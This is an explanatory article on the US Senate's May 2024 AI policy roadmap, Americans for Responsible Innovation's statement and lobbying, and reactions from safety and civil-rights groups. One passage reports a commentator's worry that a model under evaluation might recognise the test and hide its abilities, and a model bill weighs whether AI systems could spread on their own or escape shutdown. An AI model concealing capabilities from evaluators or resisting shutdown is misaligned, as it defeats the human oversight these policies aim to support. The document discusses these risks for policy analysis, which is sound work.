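# Americans for Responsible Innovation's response to the Senate AI roadmap of May 2024

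## What the Senate roadmap proposed

*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* is a 31-page policy roadmap that four United States senators published on 15 May 2024, after a year of briefings and closed meetings with outside experts. Its recommendations to Senate committees cover spending, possible legislation and further study of artificial intelligence (AI), and have no legal force. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy and had launched two months earlier, praised the roadmap the same day and asked Congress to pass legislation building on it. Most civil-society groups objected that the senators had proposed funding and study instead of rules.

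### The four senators and their forums

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, convened the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. He brought in Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, called Schumer's role unusual because majority leaders control the Senate's schedule and rarely lead on a single policy subject.

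Schumer thought ordinary hearings, in which each senator questions witnesses for five minutes, would be too slow for a subject on which Congress had almost no experience. In June 2023 he instead announced a series of "AI Insight Forums", where people who disagreed would debate at one table while legislators listened (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*). The working group first held three briefings for senators, one of them classified. It then ran nine forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023, with more than 150 experts in all.

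The first forum drew the most attention. Its 31 listed participants included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, along with the heads of unions and civil rights organisations. Axios (2023) obtained the schedule, which had three-hour sessions in the morning and afternoon. Senators could listen but could not make remarks or question the speakers. Only the four organisers asked questions, according to a second Axios (2023) report, which also noted complaints about the closed doors and the number of technology executives. The later forums had 15 to 21 participants each, and each covered one subject, such as the workforce, elections, privacy and liability, copyright, or national security.

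The eighth forum, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who had warned about advanced AI, and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of AI smarter than humans. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were on the other side of the debate. The senators wrote in their summary that participants "varied substantially in their level of concern about catastrophic and existential risks". They reported agreement mostly on the need for more research and collaboration, including standard baselines for assessing risk.

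### Why the result was guidance

In his June 2023 speech, Schumer promised to work hard towards comprehensive legislation, though he also said that committees must remain the "key drivers" of AI policy. By May 2024 he had given up on a single bill. At an AI exposition shortly before the roadmap's release, he said the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). When Young was asked at the same event whether Congress would pass a big AI regulatory bill, he answered, "Not in the really near term" (The Washington Times, 2024).

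The working group explained its approach by writing that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee" and that it meant to complement the committees' work. On the day of release, Schumer told the Senate, "It's the committees that do the legislating" (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*). He added that more than 70 senators had attended at least one forum and that he hoped to see legislation pass by the end of the year. When reporters suggested that he was putting off the hard questions, he replied, "We're not kicking the ball down the road", according to The Hill. He later called the committee chairs together and urged them to vote to send AI bills to the full Senate.

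This defence has some merit, since four senators from two parties could hardly have written binding rules for health care, banking and weapons in one document. The drawback was that every recommendation now needed a committee to adopt it before anything could happen, in an election year when each party controlled one chamber.

### The money

Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorization is a law that establishes a body or programme, sets out its duties and often names a sum that Congress may provide later. An appropriation is a separate law that provides the money, usually for one fiscal year, which begins in October. A programme can have one without the other. Congress authorized a range of research programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 but then underfunded several of them, and the working group asked for money to make up the shortfalls. A body can also run on appropriated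 money without a law of its own, but the executive branch then largely decides whether it continues to exist.

In the roadmap, the senators encouraged the Appropriations Committee to reach at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation as soon as possible. They took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) estimated that federal agencies spent about $1 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2020, and recommended that Congress double the amount every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. An appendix to the roadmap lists the last steps as $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and every year after. According to the senators, everyone at the second forum agreed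 that the government should spend at least that much.

Some press reports misstated the period of the proposed spending. Jalonick's widely distributed Associated Press story gave the proposal as $32 billion "over the next three years", but the roadmap's main text has "per year", and the three steps in the appendix alone add up to $56 billion. Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) correctly gave the figure as annual. Schumer may have added to the confusion, since in his floor speech he spoke of "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding" without giving a period.

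Spending was already far behind the commission's schedule. Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*, put non-defence AI research at about $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, including about $1.8 billion for work with AI at its core. That left a gap of roughly $29 billion a year. Congress had capped ordinary spending for the next two fiscal years, so the working group asked for emergency appropriations, which fall outside such caps. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the fiscal year 2025 total at about $3.3 billion, far below the $16 billion in the commission's plan.

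Most of the $32 billion would have gone to research and the agencies that fund it, including the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Safety was one item among many. The senators asked for money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement and testing standards. It would have covered AI testing infrastructure, the US AI Safety Institute (the NIST body that tests advanced AI models) and NIST's backlog of building repairs. The senators gave no figure for any of these, and they requested an appropriation for the institute without asking for a law to establish it.

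The roadmap gives no figure for defence funding either. The working group wanted it to be "commensurate" with the threats, risks and opportunities, and Schumer told reporters it would probably be about as large as the non-defence part. The defence priorities include military command systems and software for autonomous weapons platforms. They also include some of the roadmap's more concrete safety work, such as tools for evaluating AI models at the National Nuclear Security Administration and assessments of how AI could add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

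### Safeguarding against AI risks

The roadmap's chapter on AI risks takes up less than two pages. The senators first encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". They did not say which standards they meant, who should check the tests, or what should happen to a company that released a system anyway.

Forum participants had proposed several ways to decide which AI systems should face strict rules if Congress one day wrote them. One was to go by technical size, such as the amount of computation used in training or the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Another was to go by use, so that a system for screening job applicants would face rules that a system for recommending films would not. The working group preferred a third basis, what a system can do. Under this capabilities-based risk regime,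 a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon would face strict rules whatever its size or intended use.

The approach is attractive because a model's size is a crude guide to its danger and a general-purpose model has no single use. But it depends on tests that can reliably find dangerous abilities, and in 2024 such tests were immature. The senators knew this and suggested that committees explore "proxy metrics" until tests could measure capabilities directly, which would leave room for a threshold based on computation. They wanted the regime to cover short-, medium- and long-term risks, change as research advanced, protect companies' proprietary information and allow for continued innovation.

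The remaining requests to committees are more specific:

- Support the development of ways to test for risk. The examples include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), auditing standards, rewards for people who report flaws, and physical and cyber security standards. The senators suggested federal purchasing as one lever.
- Investigate the policy implications of releasing models openly, so that anyone can download and alter them, compared with keeping them closed.
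- Develop an "analytical framework" for deciding when the law should require pre-deployment evaluation, that is, testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release.
- Explore whether AI companies and the government need a centre for sharing information about risks, like those that already exist for some other industries.
- Develop legislation to advance research on the risks that different AI capabilities pose.

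The third item comes closest to a binding duty on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. But a committee that did what the senators asked would produce only a set of criteria. Congress would then have to decide whether to make them a requirement and who should carry out the tests.

### General intelligence and "doomsday scenarios"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. In the national security chapter, the senators noted that experts did not agree on a definition of AGI or on the threshold at which it would officially be achieved. They asked committees to define it better with expert help, assess its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then develop "an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis". They also asked committees to consider legislation to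 strengthen the intelligence agencies' monitoring of adversaries' progress towards AGI.

The same chapter contains perhaps the roadmap's most drastic idea, a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons information. The working group also asked for a framework for deciding whether and when to put export controls on powerful AI systems.

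The Senate roadmap does not use the word "extinction", but it does mention risks of that kind. In the introduction, the four senators list "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that led them to form the group, and the summary of the eighth forum covers "catastrophic and existential risks". Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* states that the senators' report "made no mention of extinction risks". That is more accurate for the recommendations, which contain neither phrase and do not directly address human extinction.

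### How firmly the senators spoke

The roadmap backed some proposals more strongly than others. The working group wrote that it "supports a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listed what the law should address, including data security, consumers' rights over their data and the companies that trade in it. On AI risk, it asked committees to "consider" a capabilities-based regime, a weaker request that a committee could meet by holding one hearing and then dropping the idea. The senators did not endorse a particular privacy bill, although Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal, the American Privacy Rights Act, was already drawing attention in Congress, as Frazier (2024) noted in *The Road to Regulating AI*.

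Other requests fall in between. The senators asked committees to "develop legislation" against online child sexual abuse material and ensure that existing protections cover AI-made images. They asked them to "consider legislation" to ban social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour. The phrase "develop legislation" occurs once in the risk chapter, in the item on research. The senators contemplated binding transparency and testing requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as those that affect people's civil rights. But they asked committees only to consider looking for gaps in existing law, to write new language "as needed", and to impose requirements "if necessary" and case by case.

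### The bills the working group named

The senators were most definite where a bill already existed. They named six, and in two cases they pointed to a single section.

| Bill | What the working group endorsed |
|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | Passing the bill, to authorize the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, and then funding it |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Funding for "grand challenge" research competitions like those in section 202 |
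| AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 4236) | Funding for competitions of the same kind |
| Small Business Technological Advancement Act (S. 2330) | Making clear that firms may spend federally backed small-business loans on software and cloud computing |
| Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act (S. 2138) | Official statistics on how automation affects jobs; the senators were "encouraged by" the bill |
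| S. 3050 | Section 3 only, a study of gaps in financial regulation |

The CREATE AI Act has the clearest endorsement, and Heinrich and Rounds were among its sponsors. None of the provisions in the table would impose a duty on companies that develop frontier models. The senators named no bill in their chapter on elections, although the Senate Rules Committee voted that same day on three bills about AI in elections, and Schumer told the Senate that he strongly supported all of them.

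## What Americans for Responsible Innovation said about the roadmap

ARI responded to the roadmap with a two-paragraph statement by its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, which contained no open criticism. He asked Congress for legislation but did not say what it should include. The statement is easier to understand given ARI's goals and the campaign for NIST funding it had helped lead in April.

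### A new advocacy group

Gastfriend and Brad Carson founded ARI in late 2023 and launched it on 6 March 2024. Carson had served two terms in the House as a Democrat from Oklahoma and was later Under Secretary of the Army. According to Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026), he was president of the University of Tulsa when he co-founded the group and did not leave to run it full time until 2025. Gastfriend had been chief executive of a digital health startup.

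In *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) promised to take money from individuals and not from industry, to avoid conflicts of interest. The two founders provided the seed money, and ARI has since accepted money from foundations as well. Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* names Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving among its supporters and rules out donations from for-profit corporations and from outside the United States. Roll Call linked some of ARI's philanthropic funders to the founders of eBay and Facebook, so the rule excludes technology companies but still allows money from fortunes made in technology.

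The founders divided ARI's work into three areas. The first was current harms, including algorithmic bias and election interference. The second was national security, including export controls and American competitiveness. The third was emerging risks, meaning threats that had only begun to appear and might develop unpredictably as AI improved.

Their main argument was that Congress did not have to invent AI regulation from nothing, because it could adapt rules from other industries that pose safety risks. Carson told Axios that "the regulatory toolkit of government is adaptable". Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* lists several of the group's proposals:

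- An AI Auditing Oversight Board would check the integrity of outside audits of AI systems, much as an existing board set up by Congress oversees the auditors of public companies.
- "Know your customer" rules, which originated in banking, would limit who could use American cloud computing to train AI models.
- A group of democracies would coordinate the supply chain for AI, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group has done for nuclear technology since the Cold War.
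- Databases of AI incidents would follow the example of cybersecurity.

ARI also wanted more money for NIST. ARI was not opposed to mandates when it launched, since at least one of its proposals, the customer rules, would have placed binding duties on companies.

### The letter on NIST funding

On 23 April, three weeks before the roadmap came out, ARI and four other organisations sent congressional appropriators a letter about NIST's budget for fiscal year 2025. The other lead organisations were BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle; the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for its 2023 warning about extinction from AI; the Federation of American Scientists; and Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy in the public interest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support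 NIST Funding Request* (2024) reports more than 90 signatories, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A copy from the Federation of American Scientists (2024) has 88 names and omits Meta and a dozen others on ARI's list.

The organisations asked Congress to give NIST the additional $47.7 million it had requested for AI research, standards and testing (ARI rounded this to $48 million). They welcomed the $10 million Congress had just provided to set up the AI Safety Institute, but pointed out that the same law cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 per cent. Many of the agency's buildings were in such poor repair that researchers were improvising ways to work around the damage.

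The letter's signatories also called technical standards, test methods and objective evaluation techniques "prerequisites for any effective AI governance framework", but did not say whether that framework should be voluntary or compulsory. This probably helps to explain why the list of signatories was so long, since a software company could want better voluntary standards from NIST while a civil rights group wanted tests that a future law could require.

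ARI's request for $48 million was about 0.15 per cent of the $32 billion in the roadmap. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the senators' figure was an annual target for many agencies, while the $48 million was a one-year addition to one account at one agency. The request was still nearly five times what Congress had given the AI Safety Institute for 2024. Congress could have met it without adopting most of the senators' spending plan, and spending nearly all of the $32 billion would not necessarily have done much for AI testing.

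### The statement of 15 May

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) "applauds" the roadmap in the headline of Gastfriend's statement. Gastfriend called the roadmap "an important step forward" and commended the four senators by name. He mostly praised its breadth, calling it "an impressive achievement" that the senators had covered current harms, American innovation, national security and emerging threats in one document. Apart from innovation, these are ARI's own three areas of work.

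He also welcomed the roadmap's "thoughtful questions for further investigation". Many civil-society groups complained about precisely this feature.

Gastfriend singled out one measure, funding for NIST. He wrote that ARI had already been advocating many of the policies in the roadmap, "such as fully funding" the agency's request for its AI work, and cited the April letter. This slightly overstates the match, since the senators had asked for NIST funding without giving a figure.

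In the second paragraph, Gastfriend wrote that Congress needed to pass legislation that "builds upon this framework" and that ARI looked forward to working with the senators and others to "refine and expand this proposal". This was the closest he came to calling the roadmap incomplete, and it hardly challenged the Senate AI Working Group, which had itself written that the roadmap was "not an exhaustive menu of policy proposals". He ended by warning, without setting a deadline, that the time for the United States to lead on global AI policy was running out and that "the cost of inaction is too high".

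In his statement, Gastfriend did not object to the senators' emphasis on funding or mention the $32 billion. He named no regulatory bill, although the Senate Rules Committee was voting on three election bills that day. He also did not propose any specific duty for AI developers, such as testing a model before release or reporting a serious incident. He did not mention the capabilities-based risk regime or the proposed framework for pre-deployment evaluation, the two parts of the roadmap that might have led to such a duty. He also left out the audit board and the customer rules from ARI's launch. The statement alone did not make clear whether ARI wanted binding rules for AI companies.

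Some politeness and little legislative detail are normal in a release-day statement, but ARI does not appear to have made any sharper public comment on the roadmap in May or June 2024. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected about twenty reactions the day after the release, and ARI's was not among them. Roll Call's article on the roadmap's critics did not quote ARI either. A week after its statement, ARI wrote that it had "lauded" the roadmap's release.

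### The forum on Capitol Hill

On 22 May, ARI held an AI Policy Impact Forum at the Capitol Visitor Center. The speakers included Todd Young, one of the roadmap's four authors; Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican; and three House Democrats, Ted Lieu, Jim Himes and Don Beyer. According to the press release from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), Young said it was time for the Senate's committees to "take the baton laid out by the plan and run with it". Gastfriend had asked for much the same thing a week earlier, but neither of them said which committee should pass which bill.

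Some other speakers were more definite. Himes wanted Congress to start with a federal data privacy law because he thought it could not easily regulate a technology built on data before settling who owns the data. Beyer hoped Congress would write parts of President Biden's executive order on AI into law. Ernst supported guardrails "as outlined in the AI roadmap", as long as they did not obstruct future opportunities.

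Carson, who moderated the discussion among the House members, described the event as ARI's first chance to bring lawmakers together for an open conversation. He said the group wanted to help them develop a framework that "balances competing priorities", including current harms, emerging risks and innovation. The press release has only a remark or two from each speaker, so it may omit tougher exchanges.

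### A voluntary reporting system

ARI made a more specific proposal to Congress in a memo on 25 June. The memo was one of fifteen that the Federation of American Scientists selected from a call for ideas on AI legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists’ AI Legislation Policy Sprint* (2024). ARI's staff had taken part in the project over the spring. The memo does not discuss the roadmap, but it develops an idea from ARI's launch that resembles the senators' suggestion of a centre for sharing information about AI risks.

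*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national hub, probably at NIST, where companies, researchers and members of the public could report AI failures. They could also report hazards that had not yet caused harm, such as a model's ability to help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Contributors could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone, and might get earlier or fuller access to the data in return for their reports. Staff would follow up credible threats and pass information to other agencies. The paper put the cost at $10–25 million a year.

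Americans for Responsible Innovation chose NIST partly because the agency does not enforce rules and has good relations with industry, which the group hoped would make companies willing to report. Its precedents were a confidential reporting system in aviation and a public list of software vulnerabilities. The weakness is that a company with something serious to hide has the least reason to volunteer it. To partly address this, the group proposed legal protection for whistleblowers, modelled on SB 1047, a California bill that would have barred employers from preventing or punishing disclosures to the government. This protection would have imposed a narrow legal duty on AI companies in an otherwise voluntary scheme.

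### The case for welcoming the roadmap

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes part of the case for its response in its undated *Ten Principles for AI Policy*. The group argues that nobody can be confident how fast AI will advance or which dangers will come with it, so the government should build "regulatory muscle", meaning the people, institutions, processes and laws it will need to respond as risks emerge. If that is right, paying for NIST's testing work is an early stage of regulation. The argument is strongest for the capabilities-based regime, which could not work without such tests.

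ARI also argued that Congress should act quickly. It said each year of inaction would make AI harder to steer and leave companies facing a patchwork of state and foreign rules. It warned that if a crisis came first, the public might lose confidence and lawmakers might then overregulate. These concerns gave ARI good reason to welcome an imperfect plan that already had bipartisan support, though ARI did not apply its argument for speed to the roadmap.

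The same principles include a preference for voluntary methods, such as government purchasing and standards, over mandates "when possible". So conviction, as well as tact, may help explain why Gastfriend did not mention duties on developers.

The rest of the case is inferred from ARI's conduct. Any AI bill would need support from Schumer and from Republicans such as Young and Rounds, and ARI was plainly trying to work with such people. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists a former legislative director to Young among the outside lobbyists on ARI's early filings, and the group's own lobbyists had worked for Democratic senators and in the White House budget office. ARI had presumably invited Young to the forum before the roadmap came out, so his appearance does not prove that praise gained the group access. But publicly criticizing the senators would have been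 an awkward start for a new group that depended on such relationships.

ARI also wasn't giving up much chance of a regulatory bill. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI expert who had briefed the working group and found the roadmap inadequate, told Roll Call that the senators probably couldn't have advanced specific legislation in an election year. Money for NIST was a more realistic goal because Congress has to deal with appropriations every year. ARI continued to lobby for it. In its lobbying report for July to September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) gave its expenses as $230,000 and listed the bill that funds NIST among its subjects.

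This approach had some early success. On 25 July the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would let NIST spend up to $47.7 million on the AI Safety Institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) said the committee did so "following ARI's request". Four days later the group asked Congress to authorize the institute by law, a step the senators had left out of the roadmap. The funding took longer, and in January 2025 ARI was still requesting the same $47.7 million in its *Policy Recommendations* (2025).

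None of this seems to have required Gastfriend to keep quiet about the roadmap's gaps. Public Knowledge, which had led the NIST letter alongside ARI, welcomed parts of the roadmap but named three omissions. Another signatory, the Center for AI Policy, complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* that the roadmap "has no destination". ARI could have praised the senators' work and asked for one concrete duty on developers in the same statement. By August 2026, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), ARI was calling for binding federal safety standards.

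## How other AI safety and civil-society groups responded

Nearly every advocacy group that commented on the roadmap wanted Congress to legislate, but they disagreed about whether the senators had brought legislation closer and which harms a law should address first.

### Groups concerned about catastrophic risk

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, praised the roadmap and asked for regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, is an MIT professor who led a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. He had attended one of the Insight Forums. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) applauded the senators for an "important step toward tangible legislation" and was glad they had recognised the risks from AGI. He called for "commonsense regulation" as soon as possible and said the United States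 was already far behind Europe. OpenAI and Google had both released new models that week, in his view "without meaningful guardrails or oversight". A month later, the institute published recommendations that could form the basis of bills in *Turning Vision into Action* (2024).

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that also worked on catastrophic risk, was much harsher. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said the roadmap had no destination because a year of "listening sessions" had not produced any draft legislation. He complained that the senators had only urged Congress to "analyze" the risks. The center had published draft legislation of its own five weeks before the roadmap came out.

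### The Responsible Advanced AI Act

The Center for AI Policy announced its draft model legislation on 9 April 2024 in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and hoped that congressional offices would use "part or all" of it.

 It would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the draft section by section in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*. By his account, the agency would sort AI systems into four tiers:

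| Tier | Systems covered | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those that used fewer than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in their final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At first, those that used more, unless they belong in a higher tier | Register the training plan in advance, test every month, and stop and report if the system scores 80 per cent on any listed benchmark |
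| High concern | Those with an ability that could pose a major security risk, or with abilities near the frontier | Obtain permits and take precautions |
| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to decide within 30 months |

A developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and release. Three randomly chosen judges would rule on each application within 60 days, and the developer could appeal. For a release permit, the judges would consider whether the developer could monitor the system and shut it down, and whether the system could spread on its own or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers of specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages.

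Developers would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Anyone who trained a system after the agency had refused a permit could go to prison. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, during which the government could seize model weights or halt all work on frontier AI.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz supported most of its core ideas but thought the computing threshold was too low and the permit criteria were vague enough to let officials favour established companies. He also concluded that a high-concern model with openly released weights would fail most of the tests for release, because its developer could no longer control who used or altered it.

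The Center for AI Policy's draft is closer in design to the roadmap than Green-Lowe's criticism suggests. The senators had asked committees to consider rules based on capabilities, with proxy metrics where tests fell short. The draft used computation as its first proxy and benchmark results as its second. Unlike the roadmap, though, it would have bound companies.

### A more favourable reading

Zvi Mowshowitz also went through the roadmap line by line, in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, and concluded that "at bare minimum, it is not a loss". He was pleased that the senators preferred to base rules on capabilities rather than intended use. He also welcomed their interest in export controls and in security mechanisms built into AI chips. He inferred that the senators were probably split over existential risk and had therefore included many of the important safety proposals but justified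 them in ordinary terms.

He admitted that the senators "punt" on the answers to their own questions. But in his closing list he credits them with "requiring safety testing of frontier models before release". That is too generous, because they had asked only for a framework for deciding when the law should require it.

Mowshowitz worried most about relying on tests. A test can miss a dangerous ability because the testers wrote poor prompts, because the ability would emerge only after a little more training, or because the model recognised the test and hid what it could do. He also thought the senators were wrong to assume that a model becomes dangerous only on release, since a sufficiently advanced one might do harm during training.

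The economist Tyler Cowen, whose column Mowshowitz quotes, cited the Senate roadmap as evidence that the AI safety movement was fading. The Center for AI Safety covered the roadmap as a news item in *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, below a lead story arguing that AI companies' voluntary commitments were insufficient.

### Harms that AI was already causing

Civil-rights groups objected first to how little the senators had said about discrimination. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave the example of tenant-screening software, which can attach one person's criminal or eviction record to another person with a similar name. These errors fall hardest on Black and Latino people. In his statement, which Miller and Hendrix published with many of the others, Venzke complained that the senators only acknowledged that "some have concerns" about such effects. He wanted a law that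 would ensure people knew when AI was used to make decisions about them and could turn to a human alternative. It would also require audits and make organisations stop using any system whose discrimination they could not fix.

Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said the roadmap was more like a treadmill, with "lots of energy expended, but little forward movement". His group had its own model law, the Online Civil Rights Act, which would prohibit algorithmic discrimination and require testing for bias before and after deployment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the document a roadmap for developing AI but not for regulating it. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix.

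Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, was more positive at first. She called the roadmap "a first small step", welcomed the bipartisan agreement and praised the passages on privacy and workers. But she told Roll Call that the senators had focused "almost solely" on the investment needed to bolster large technology companies.

Venzke's "merely" is a little unfair, because the senators also asked committees to look for gaps in existing law and to consider testing and transparency requirements for high-risk uses. Mowshowitz thought these passages should worry AI companies more than the ones on catastrophic risk, because a company that could not explain its system's decisions might be unable to use it legally. But this would happen only if committees took up the suggestion, and the senators proposed none of the remedies the ACLU listed.

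The ACLU and Fight for the Future's *Schumer’s new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* also criticised the plans for defence. Venzke pointed out that the senators supported more money for military and intelligence uses of AI but almost no mandatory safeguards on surveillance, watchlists or lethal force. Evan Greer, Fight for the Future's director, found almost nothing meaningful in the roadmap on policing, immigration or workers' rights.

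### The closed forums

The second complaint was about how the senators reached their conclusions. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, called the nine forums "a stalling tactic". They said the forums had diverted momentum for regulation into a closed process that industry dominated. Greer said that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and the facial-recognition firm Clearview AI had received far more time than human rights groups.

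A coalition of critics reported in *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), the shadow report described below, that 41 per cent of forum participants were affiliated with technology companies. The coalition had stronger evidence about who was missing. It said that the forum on high-impact uses included no critics of law-enforcement technology, and that the one on national security included no critics of the technology used to police migrants. Nasser Eledroos of Color Of Change, a racial justice group, told Hendrix (2024), in *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*, that his organisation had attended a forum but that many of the coalition's members had never been invited.

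The critics also pointed to lobbying. Roll Call cited figures showing that the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI had risen from 158 to 460 in a year. The coalition added that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023, though that total covers all subjects, not only AI. These figures indicate how hard companies were trying to influence Congress, but not which sentences of the roadmap resulted from their lobbying.

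Schumer replied that the working group meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees. Chris Lewis, president of Public Knowledge, defended the forums as education, arguing that senators who understood AI would make fewer mistakes. But within days Public Knowledge called the process "anything but transparent", while acknowledging that it was one of the few civil-society groups the senators had invited.

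The charge of stalling is harder to settle. Committees could write bills during the forums, and the Senate Rules Committee had three ready on the day the roadmap came out. But Schumer met with the committee chairs only after the roadmap was finished, and Eledroos asked why he could not have done so seven or eight months earlier.

### Who would benefit from the money

Kak and Myers West also warned that $32 billion a year could strengthen the companies that already control the infrastructure for AI. Myers West told Hendrix that public money would probably end up with the same few firms because the market was so concentrated. Most of it would reach them indirectly, since the senators wanted to fund research agencies rather than companies. A university, for example, might spend much of a federal grant on renting computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Without a breakdown of the $32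 billion, nobody could say how much these firms would receive this way.

The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board called the plan a pork barrel and, as Mowshowitz reported, cited a forecast that private investment in AI in the United States would reach $82 billion the following year. In the board's view, the industry did not need a subsidy. AI Now, by contrast, worried that the public would subsidize companies without getting any control over how they used the money.

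### What the shadow report demanded

Thirteen organisations wrote the shadow report and released it on 20 May, five days after the roadmap. They included AI Now, EPIC, Accountable Tech, Color Of Change, Friends of the Earth and the Open Markets Institute. About 40 other organisations and individuals signed it, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Fight for the Future, Greenpeace USA and the linguist Emily Bender. EPIC (2024) put the total at 53. The ACLU, the Leadership Conference and the Lawyers' Committee are not on either list.

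The coalition declined to analyse the roadmap in depth, calling it "futile to engage" with the product of such a process. Instead, it compiled 206 books, articles and other resources to show that Congress already had enough evidence to act. It also called for enforceable laws in eleven areas: racial justice, immigration, accountability, labour, privacy, competition, consumer protection, democracy, industrial policy, poverty and climate change.

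Some of these demands are broad, but others would change what companies and agencies could do:

- Companies and public authorities would have to show that an AI system was beneficial before using it.
- Police and immigration agencies would suspend their use of AI until it met essential safeguards.
- The law would limit how much personal data companies could collect and whether they could reuse it to train AI.
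- Workers would have a decisive say in how employers used AI.
- Technology companies would report every year on the energy use, waste and pollution of their AI systems.
- Regulators would break open, where possible, the largest companies' control of computing power and data.

The coalition did not oppose public spending on AI. It wanted the government to fund tools for checking companies' claims and to judge research proposals by their social and environmental effects. When Hendrix suggested that the coalition was fairly close to the Senate on industrial policy, Eledroos agreed that there was "a lot more alignment there".

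### Partial support

Several groups took positions between those of the coalition and the roadmap's supporters. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said that the senators did "a good job of highlighting key issues" but endorsed few specific solutions. In Public Citizen's *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*, he treated that day's committee vote on political deepfakes as the first test of whether Congress would do more. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the senators had identified the right risks. She wanted to see whether they would help pass the "guardrails" they had described as well as the funding.

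Public Knowledge approved of the roadmap's support for a privacy law and its attention to discrimination and deepfakes. It objected that the roadmap had too little on competition, no mention of fair use in copyright, and no plan for lasting oversight. It thought Congress should give that oversight to a specialist digital regulator. It later backed many of the shadow report's goals and its criticism of the process, and proposed openness, including open-source AI, as a twelfth area for action.

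Industry was mostly pleased, with IBM, the software trade group BSA and the technology lobby Chamber of Progress all welcoming the roadmap.

### The dispute over which harms come first

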